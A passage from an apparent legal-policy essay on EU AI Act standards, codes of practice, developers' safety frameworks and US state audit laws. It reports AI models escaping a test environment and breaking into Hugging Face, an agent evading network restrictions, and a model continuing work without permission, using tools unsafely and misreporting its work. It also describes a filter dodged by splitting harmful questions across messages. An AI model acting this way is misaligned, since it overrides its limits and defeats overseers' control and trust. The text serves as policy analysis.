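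The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21, according to a questionnaire that one of the committee's task groups sent out in March 2025. This is fairly weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission has no official figures, the list of members doesn't show their employers, and a count of members doesn't show who does most of the drafting. The Commission also defended industry's role, saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules because they would exclude experts from firms that provide AI systems.

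The European Ombudsman's inquiry was still open in October 2026, so she had not yet ruled on the complaint. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the drafting and tries to include different groups. But she thought important issues remained, especially the lack of public access to minutes, agendas and the names of participants, and she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could require more openness.

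These complaints don't show that any of the standards are bad. A committee full of company experts could write an excellent standard for robustness. But who writes a standard matters more when it sets how much harm is acceptable, as S does with its ceiling, because that choice isn't purely technical.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Article 43 requires the engineering firm to carry out a conformity assessment before it can sell W. For a water system like W, the firm does this itself. It checks its quality management system and W's technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on W. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party declaration, not a certificate.

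Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, have stricter rules. If the provider has fully applied cited standards or common specifications, it can either assess the system itself or go to a notified body, the role TÜV Rheinland had for PIP. If it hasn't, or if none exist, it must go to a notified body. So whether a standard is judged good enough can also determine whether anyone independent assesses the system.

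AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, follows the procedure for that product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't automatically require a notified body. The manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own law allows it.

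The Omnibus also gives the Commission a larger role when one company makes both the model and the system built on it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act, then supervises the system as well, with some exceptions. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for it. The Commission, having judged the standard, would then also be responsible for judging whether a product complies with the law.

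None of these high-risk requirements apply yet. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as W, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists these deadlines first among the changes companies should prioritise.

One of the main reasons the Parliament and Council gave was that the standards weren't ready. Although standards are voluntary and a provider can show in other ways that it meets the Act, legislators decided that companies couldn't reasonably apply the requirements without more detailed instructions. The Act's requirements are general, so much of what "robust" will mean for W depends on what JTC 21 writes.

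The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If the firm lawfully sells one copy of W before December 2027, it can keep selling W afterwards without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Two water systems that behave identically could therefore both be legal to sell in 2028, although only the newer one would have to meet those requirements.

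### What the Act asks of a general-purpose model

The Act places duties on M's developer, and the Commission enforces them. It does not require anyone to carry out a conformity assessment of M. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

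Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, a class that includes frontier models such as M. The developer must evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other attacks.

| | W, a high-risk system | M, a model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
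| Conformity assessment before release | Yes, by the provider | No |
| Usual way to show compliance | Harmonised standards | The Code of Practice |
| Who judges that document | The Commission | The Commission and the AI Board |
| Effect of following it | Presumption of conformity | No presumption |
| Who can act if it is compliant but dangerous | National authority, under Article 82 | The Commission, under Article 93 |

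Under Article 40, harmonised standards for general-purpose models would carry the same presumption. But the Commission says in its public answers that the standards now in development focus on high-risk systems. M's developer therefore can't get the presumption for its duties under Articles 53 and 55 by following any of them.

### The August 2025 opinion on the Code

The Code of Practice fills this gap. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage the drafting of codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, reports that 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025.

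Article 56 also requires the AI Office and the AI Board, an advisory body of the member states, to assess whether a code covers those duties and publish their view of its adequacy. They had very little time, because the duties would apply from 2 August. The Commission published its opinion on 1 August and found the Code adequate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the Board reached the same conclusion in a separate assessment.

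MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes the Commission's reasons. The Commission compared each chapter with the articles it was supposed to cover. It found that the transparency chapter covers the documentation duties because it includes a standard form that lets providers record and update details of their models. The copyright chapter requires providers to have a copyright policy, keep known piracy websites out of their training data and respect websites' instructions to automated collectors. The Commission found that this supports compliance with the copyright duty, although following the chapter doesn't mean a provider complies with copyright law in general.

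For Article 55, the Commission relied on the safety and security chapter. It found the guidance adequate because signatories commit to assessing and reducing systemic risks before and after release, evaluating their models, protecting them from attack and reporting serious incidents promptly. It also pointed to the appendices, which explain how to carry out the evaluations.

The Commission then checked the Code against Article 56's rules for codes, such as having clear objectives and taking account of the people affected. Article 56 also calls for key performance indicators "as appropriate", and the Code has none. The Commission accepted this for now because providers were only starting to apply the Code and differ a lot in capacity, but it encouraged them to develop indicators later. The lack of indicators is a weakness because it will make it harder for the Commission to find out whether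 the Code is reducing risk or only producing documents.

MediaLaws mainly criticises the opinion for largely avoiding the complaints about how the experts wrote the Code. The four working groups had about 300 members each, but only their chairs and vice-chairs drafted the text. Model providers had special workshops with these drafters, to which civil society groups and academics were not invited. As with JTC 21, this is a reason to examine the Code closely, but it is not evidence that the content is wrong.

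The opinion mainly addresses whether the Code covers the duties in the Act. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, because under the Code each provider chooses and justifies its own criteria. The Commission would still have to decide whether those criteria were defensible.

### Can part of a code be inadequate?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has complained that the Code does not match the Act on energy use (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Act requires providers to document a model's energy consumption, including during development, but the Code exempts them in some cases where the data are missing.

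Lagodinsky wanted the Commission to bring the Code into line with the Act. The Commission answered that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and has asked the Commission to explain why it can't assess individual elements of the Code (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

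The Commission's position is hard to reconcile with how it treats standards. It could cite the machinery standard without the part about the driver's view, so everyone knew which part to be careful with. If it can only accept or reject a whole code, it may have to approve one that is mostly good but contains a mistake. Suppose M's developer uses the energy exemption exactly as the Code describes, and Lagodinsky is right about the Act. The developer would then comply with a Code officially found to be adequate and still break the law.

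### Why following the Code creates no presumption

Lawyers have disagreed about what the August 2025 opinion did for signatories, and two of their published claims are wrong. MediaLaws wrote that adherence to the Code gives signatories a presumption of compliance with the Act. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* claimed that the endorsement gave the Code "general validity".

Articles 53 and 55 let providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but they give a presumption of conformity only to providers who follow a harmonised standard. The Parliament and Council confirmed this in the explanatory recitals of the Omnibus, which say that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant that presumption. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles,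 and here the articles support the same reading.

Under the original Article 56, the Code could gain general validity across the EU only if the Commission approved it through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of the member states. Lagodinsky asked the Commission to do this, and the Ombudsman asked how the Commission would decide. The Commission had not approved the Code this way when the Omnibus removed its power to do so in July 2026. The Parliament and Council reasoned that codes have too little legal effect to need an implementing act, and that providers can rely on a code once it has been found adequate.

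The Commission has since used the same procedure for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026 and that the AI Board endorsed the assessment the next day.

If M's developer followed a cited standard, the Commission would have to disprove its compliance with the duties the standard covers. If it follows the Code, its adherence is evidence in its favour, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that it complies. Crowell & Moring warns clients in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that adherence isn't conclusive and doesn't provide legal certainty.

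Signing the Code is voluntary but still has practical advantages. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that, for signatories, it would focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Article 101 also requires it to take a provider's commitments under a code into account when setting a fine. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other adequate means. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) expects such developers to face closer scrutiny, which gives them a strong incentive to sign.

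### Compliant systems that still present a risk

Even if W meets every requirement of the Act, an authority may be able to order changes to it. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to people's health or safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. Suppose W complies, but its false alarms keep cutting off the water to a dialysis clinic in one city. The national authority must require the firm to remove the risk, and the firm must correct every copy of W it has sold in the EU. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

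Under EU product law, a product "presents a risk" only if the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose and normal or foreseeable use. The authority therefore has to make a value judgement about W itself, not about the standard that W meets.

W may have complied with Article 9 even if the danger to the clinic is unacceptable. A supporter of the adequacy view could object that Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. An unacceptable risk will sometimes mean that the firm broke Article 9, and the authority should then treat W as non-compliant. But the firm may have judged the risk carefully on the evidence it had, and nobody may have known that the clinic's pipes were connected to W's valve. Article 9 also limits the firm's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If every unacceptable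 risk proved a breach, Article 82 would never apply.

Article 82 therefore counts strongly against the adequacy view as an account of how EU law uses "complies". It also makes the distinction less dangerous, because the authority can protect the clinic without first proving that the firm did something wrong.

### The Commission's powers over models

Article 82 doesn't apply to M, but the Commission has similar powers over general-purpose models. It can request documents from M's developer under Article 91. If the documents don't show whether the developer has met its duties, the AI Office can evaluate M itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It can also evaluate M to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can demand access to M, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing.

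Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It doesn't need to find that the developer broke the Code or the Act.

Suppose M's developer has followed the whole Code, and the AI Office's experts then discover that M can plan an attack on a water company if they spread the questions over a dozen messages. The Commission can ask for better safeguards straight away. Whether the developer should have found the problem is a separate question, which matters if the Commission wants to fine it for breaching Article 55. If the developer promises to fix the problem, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. If the developer refuses a request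 under Article 93, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. It warned its members that the delay for high-risk systems does not mean a general slowdown in enforcement. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If M came out in July 2025, its developer could still be preparing its documentation today, while a competitor that released a similar model a month later would already have to show that it complies.

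## Compliance with safety frameworks that developers write themselves

Under the Code of Practice, M's developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the Commission can ask whether those criteria are defensible. A safety framework gives the developer more freedom, because the developer writes the standard it has to follow and is the first to judge whether it has followed it. Some parts of these frameworks therefore resemble Hart's game of scorer's discretion.

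### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

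Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold, using "holistic judgment" as well as the test results. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it is released, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. The group assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

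The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two sets of safeguards for each threshold, one that Anthropic plans to implement itself and one that it thinks every frontier developer ought to implement. The second set usually requires a "strong argument" that a particular catastrophe won't become much more likely. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow this second set unilaterally. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

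| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for biological weapons | "Meaningful" help to a novice in making a known threat | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training |
| How good safeguards should be | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A "strong argument", recommended for the whole industry |
| Who decides | The leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
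| What a rival's conduct can change | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on three conditions | Anthropic promises to delay a model only in some competitive situations |

If M's developer adopted either text, it would have to decide for itself how much help to a saboteur is "meaningful" or "significant". The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic's officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, makes the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

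Other parts of the frameworks, such as deadlines, leave much less to judgement, and a developer can clearly fail to meet them. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of the letter of its first policy in a few ways (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain it hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety buffer mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

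### Framework promises as legal duties

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

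The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it reviews those safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased models, the response to safety incidents, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with the new text and a justification.

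The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. This makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, although the company still chooses what to promise.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by banning the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged the danger of the model itself, even if the developer had followed its own rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

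Neither law lets a regulator reject a framework just because it is too weak. California could object if M's developer left out its thresholds, since the framework would be incomplete, but it could not object that the thresholds were too high. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer might be penalized for publishing a weak framework and claiming that it keeps people safe. That rule wouldn't apply if the developer described its weak safeguards honestly.

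Where developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, they have an incentive to promise less. A developer that promises a lot risks a fine whenever it falls short, while one that promises only "appropriate" measures is much less likely to break its commitments. Public criticism and customers who read the frameworks push developers to promise more, but it is hard to know how much either matters.

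It also isn't always obvious which document the law applies to. Anthropic handles the requirements of SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a breach of California law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which builds on its Preparedness Framework and covers SB 53 and the EU's Code (OpenAI, 2026). If a news report says a company broke "its safety framework", a lawyer would first need to find out which document the report means.

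### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

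OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

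The disputed passage is in a table. One column, headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", lists the safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The list doesn't make these conditional on autonomy, which supports the Midas Project's position. But the next column, which describes the risks, lists the danger that a model could get around OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If each safeguard is meant for a particular risk, as the heading suggests, the condition on the risk arguably applies to the safeguard too.

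A second table in the framework covers long-range autonomy. One possible response it lists is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. The Midas Project could read this as confirming that every High model needs such safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the entry is about models that already have long-range autonomy. On that reading, though, the first table's requirement would add little for cybersecurity, since a High model with that autonomy might need the report anyway.

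The Midas Project's reading of the safeguards column seems more natural, because a drafter who wanted the condition to apply there could easily have repeated it, but OpenAI's reading is still possible. Choosing between them wouldn't settle whether OpenAI complied. On OpenAI's reading, that would depend on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and on the Midas Project's, on whether OpenAI was using the model on a large scale internally, since the requirement covers internal use and not public release.

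According to the same safety report, treating the model as High activated the associated safeguards. OpenAI would therefore have had a weak defence if it had argued that the framework wasn't triggered because it never established that the model was High.

The dispute was first about what the framework required and then about whether OpenAI had done it, and neither question depended on whether the framework was any good. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have ended the argument by announcing what it had meant. A developer's explanation of its own words deserves some weight, but if the developer can resolve every ambiguity in its own favour after a model is ready, outsiders can no longer show that it broke a vague rule. Under SB 53, a court would have the final say if the attorney general brought a case. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, though they might not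 treat a framework the same way.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

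Anthropic's reason, given in the current text, is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety.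 Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction.

The promise doesn't cover a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its promises don't cover. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead in a dangerous field and a major reason is that others are adding to the risk anyway.

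Suppose Anthropic's model M passed the next threshold before adequate safeguards were ready, while a careless rival was a month behind. Anthropic's first policy would have required it to pause, so releasing M would have been a breach. The current policy would allow the release, even though M would be just as dangerous.

Anthropic changed the rule openly, so there was little to dispute about fulfilment. The dispute is over adequacy. One objection is that any developer can reason that its pause would only help someone worse, and if they all believe this, nobody pauses. Another is that Anthropic judges for itself how big its lead is. OpenAI's framework also lets it respond to careless rivals, but under tighter conditions. OpenAI may relax its requirements only if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also announce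 the change, find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's new policy is unusual because the company openly distinguishes what it will do from what it thinks would keep catastrophic risk low. Even if Anthropic follows its plans, this distinction gives readers reason to doubt that the plans are enough.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

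In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to revise the framework.

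OpenAI presented these changes as filling gaps in its rules, not as correcting a breach of them. As with the 737 MAX, some of the rules themselves needed fixing. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and hadn't monitored every training run or other use in which models had tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

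There was also a question of whether OpenAI had followed its framework with another model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But on 18 August OpenAI reported that some training and evaluation of Astra was continuing under its strictest security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

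OpenAI has two possible answers. It had not yet found that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. And the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, which it could say it had done by introducing the new requirements. The framework again leaves OpenAI to judge whether they were good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and described the safeguards such a model needs.

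In the framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the text before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI was still describing that update as future work. This was probably not a breach, because OpenAI had not promised the update, but it shows how quickly a model's capabilities can outpace the rules written for it.

One of the new rules sets a time limit, which makes it much easier to check than a rule that depends on a word like "sufficiently". If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the responsible teams, who are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the system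 raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. If this was an alert of the highest priority, the teams seem to have missed the 30-minute deadline by a wide margin.

The industry had no common standard for when to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's insistence, a few days earlier, that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Each company was judging its own models by its own rules, so OpenAI's pause couldn't show that Anthropic should have paused too.

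### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October, because the model had done badly in internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint also reports that the model sometimes continued projects without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. However, it had become less likely to reduce its effort when a task got difficult. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would act without authorisation.

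Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that Jain told CNBC the company has an "extremely high bar" for models it releases to users. The published accounts of the decision don't connect this bar to any clause of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One example the framework gives of what OpenAI might try to show about a model is that it has given "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception, but no one else could apply that as a limit. Without knowing where the bar is, an outsider can't check whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed it or whether the models OpenAI did release had passed, even though the decision looks like an ordinary case of a model being tested against a standard and failing.

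The decision still counts against the most cynical view of self-assessment, that a developer will always pass its own model. OpenAI gave up a planned launch just before its annual developers' conference. It may also have been protecting its reputation, since its safety record was already under scrutiny, but it still held the model back.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions, and OpenAI still decides whether the combined protections are sufficient.

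### Grading the frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by the outside researchers Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposes a more systematic way to judge whether frameworks are adequate. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. They cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell if it did. A developer could do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by strictly following a poor framework.

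In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost no company had put a number on how much risk it would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

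These scores are useful for finding what a framework leaves out. But the researchers graded documents, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a model is 35% safe or that the company keeps 35% of its promises. A careful company with a short framework could score worse than a careless one with a long framework. The scores also depend on judgments about which criteria to include and how much each should count. They can become outdated, too. Anthropic replaced its policy about two months after the paper came out, so its score is for a version that no longer applies.

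### The case for rules that change

Supporters of this approach argue that early rules that companies can revise are better than fixed rules written too soon. Anthropic's changes to its own policy are good examples. It extended its testing deadline from three months to six because the shorter deadline pushed teams to test often rather than more thoroughly. It stopped fixing its evaluations in advance because they might miss new dangers or signal danger too early. It also found that listing the exact safeguards for future models was too rigid, and now asks what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. If legislators had written the 2023 policy into law, developers might still have to run tests that Anthropic itself considers obsolete.

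Legislators also drew on early frameworks. GovAI credits them with helping to lay the foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. It would have been hard for California to require companies to follow their frameworks if nobody had yet tried to write one.

These are good reasons to revise rules, but they don't settle who should revise them or when. The company that has to obey a rule is in a bad position to judge whether the rule is obsolete or just inconvenient. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy. It clarified the new version of the threshold in April and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress stays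 constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which is a reasonable explanation. There is no evidence that it changed the wording to avoid its obligations. But the threshold also determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when Anthropic has to delay a model or, if it has heavily redacted a Risk Report, obtain an outside review. Any change to the wording can make those duties apply sooner or later.

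Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with the previous version for most recent versions of its safety framework. Its log doesn't list one for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite, so readers who want to know what the old rules would have required of a new model have to compare the two texts themselves.

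## Independent review: auditing compliance or judging adequacy

An outside reviewer can make up for some of the weaknesses of self-assessment, depending on what she is asked to find out. Suppose M's developer promises in its framework to test every model before release, and to hold back any that succeeds in at least 95 of 100 simulated attacks on a water plant. An auditor who checks whether the developer keeps its promises could honestly report no problems. A reviewer who judges whether the promises are good enough would object to the threshold, because it lets the developer release a model that succeeds in 94 attacks. Someone reviewing a safety case, which argues that a particular model is acceptably safe for a particular use, would judge the developer's argument about M and might hardly mention the framework.

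### What an Illinois audit covers

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. That slightly overstates the requirement, because the auditor must examine the developer's compliance but might never test a model. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

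Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers of the same size as California's SB 53 does. From January 2028, these developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check whether they have met this and related requirements. Since following the framework is one of the requirements, the auditor must also check whether the developer has kept the promises in it.

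The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied". If there are material deviations, the auditor must explain them and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough power. The lead auditor signs the report, which includes the audit staff, any conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the information they reviewed.

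The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so the auditor needs some judgement even to report on compliance. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its own deadline, and few auditors would call that a material deviation if nothing depended on those three days. But a three-day delay would matter a lot if M's developer released M during it and the late tests then showed that M could attack a water plant. The auditor has to understand what the deadline was for to tell the two cases apart.

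She also uses judgement when she assesses internal controls, but there she is judging whether the company is organised to do what it promised. She might find that the person responsible for testing reports to the head of sales and can't delay a launch. This finding would be equally serious whether the framework's threshold was 20 successful attacks or 95.

The framework must also describe how the developer reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before it releases a model. The auditor can look for minutes of that review and check that the right people took part. The Act doesn't require her to repeat the review and reach her own conclusion, but she may have to if the developer has promised "sufficient" safeguards. A developer that wants an easier audit could promise only the safeguards that its own committee considers sufficient.

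The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act also gives state officials access to the report, again with redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. A developer that breaks its framework or skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An unfavourable report is not itself a violation. The state's attorney general would have to sue, and the Act does not make the auditor's finding binding on either side.

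A developer can also comply with the Illinois Act by following federal rules. The state's emergency management agency has to designate federal laws or guidance documents that it judges substantially equivalent to the Illinois rules or stricter, including on independent audits. A developer that declares it will use this route is "deemed in compliance" with the Act only to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. If it fails to meet them, it also violates the Act.

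### Controls that operate "as intended"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page, voluntary agreement. Each company promises to have internal controls over its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three.

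Under the Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside reviewer assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Accountants who examine the security of computer-service companies ask separately whether a control is well designed and whether it operates effectively. The Accord's wording fits the question about operation much better than the one about design.

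But the result can depend on how the company describes its intention. Suppose M's developer builds a filter to block any single message that asks for sabotage instructions. The filter blocks all such messages, so it operates as intended, even though the dozen innocent-looking questions still get through. If the developer had written that the filter was intended to stop M from helping saboteurs, the same filter would fail. The Accord gives companies less freedom to define the aim in one area, because it commits them to controls that ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An auditor could use that aim to criticise a control even if it does what its designers planned.

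The Accord is therefore closest to a compliance audit, though the auditor compares the company's controls with the company's own intentions, not necessarily with a published framework. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards and best practices themselves.

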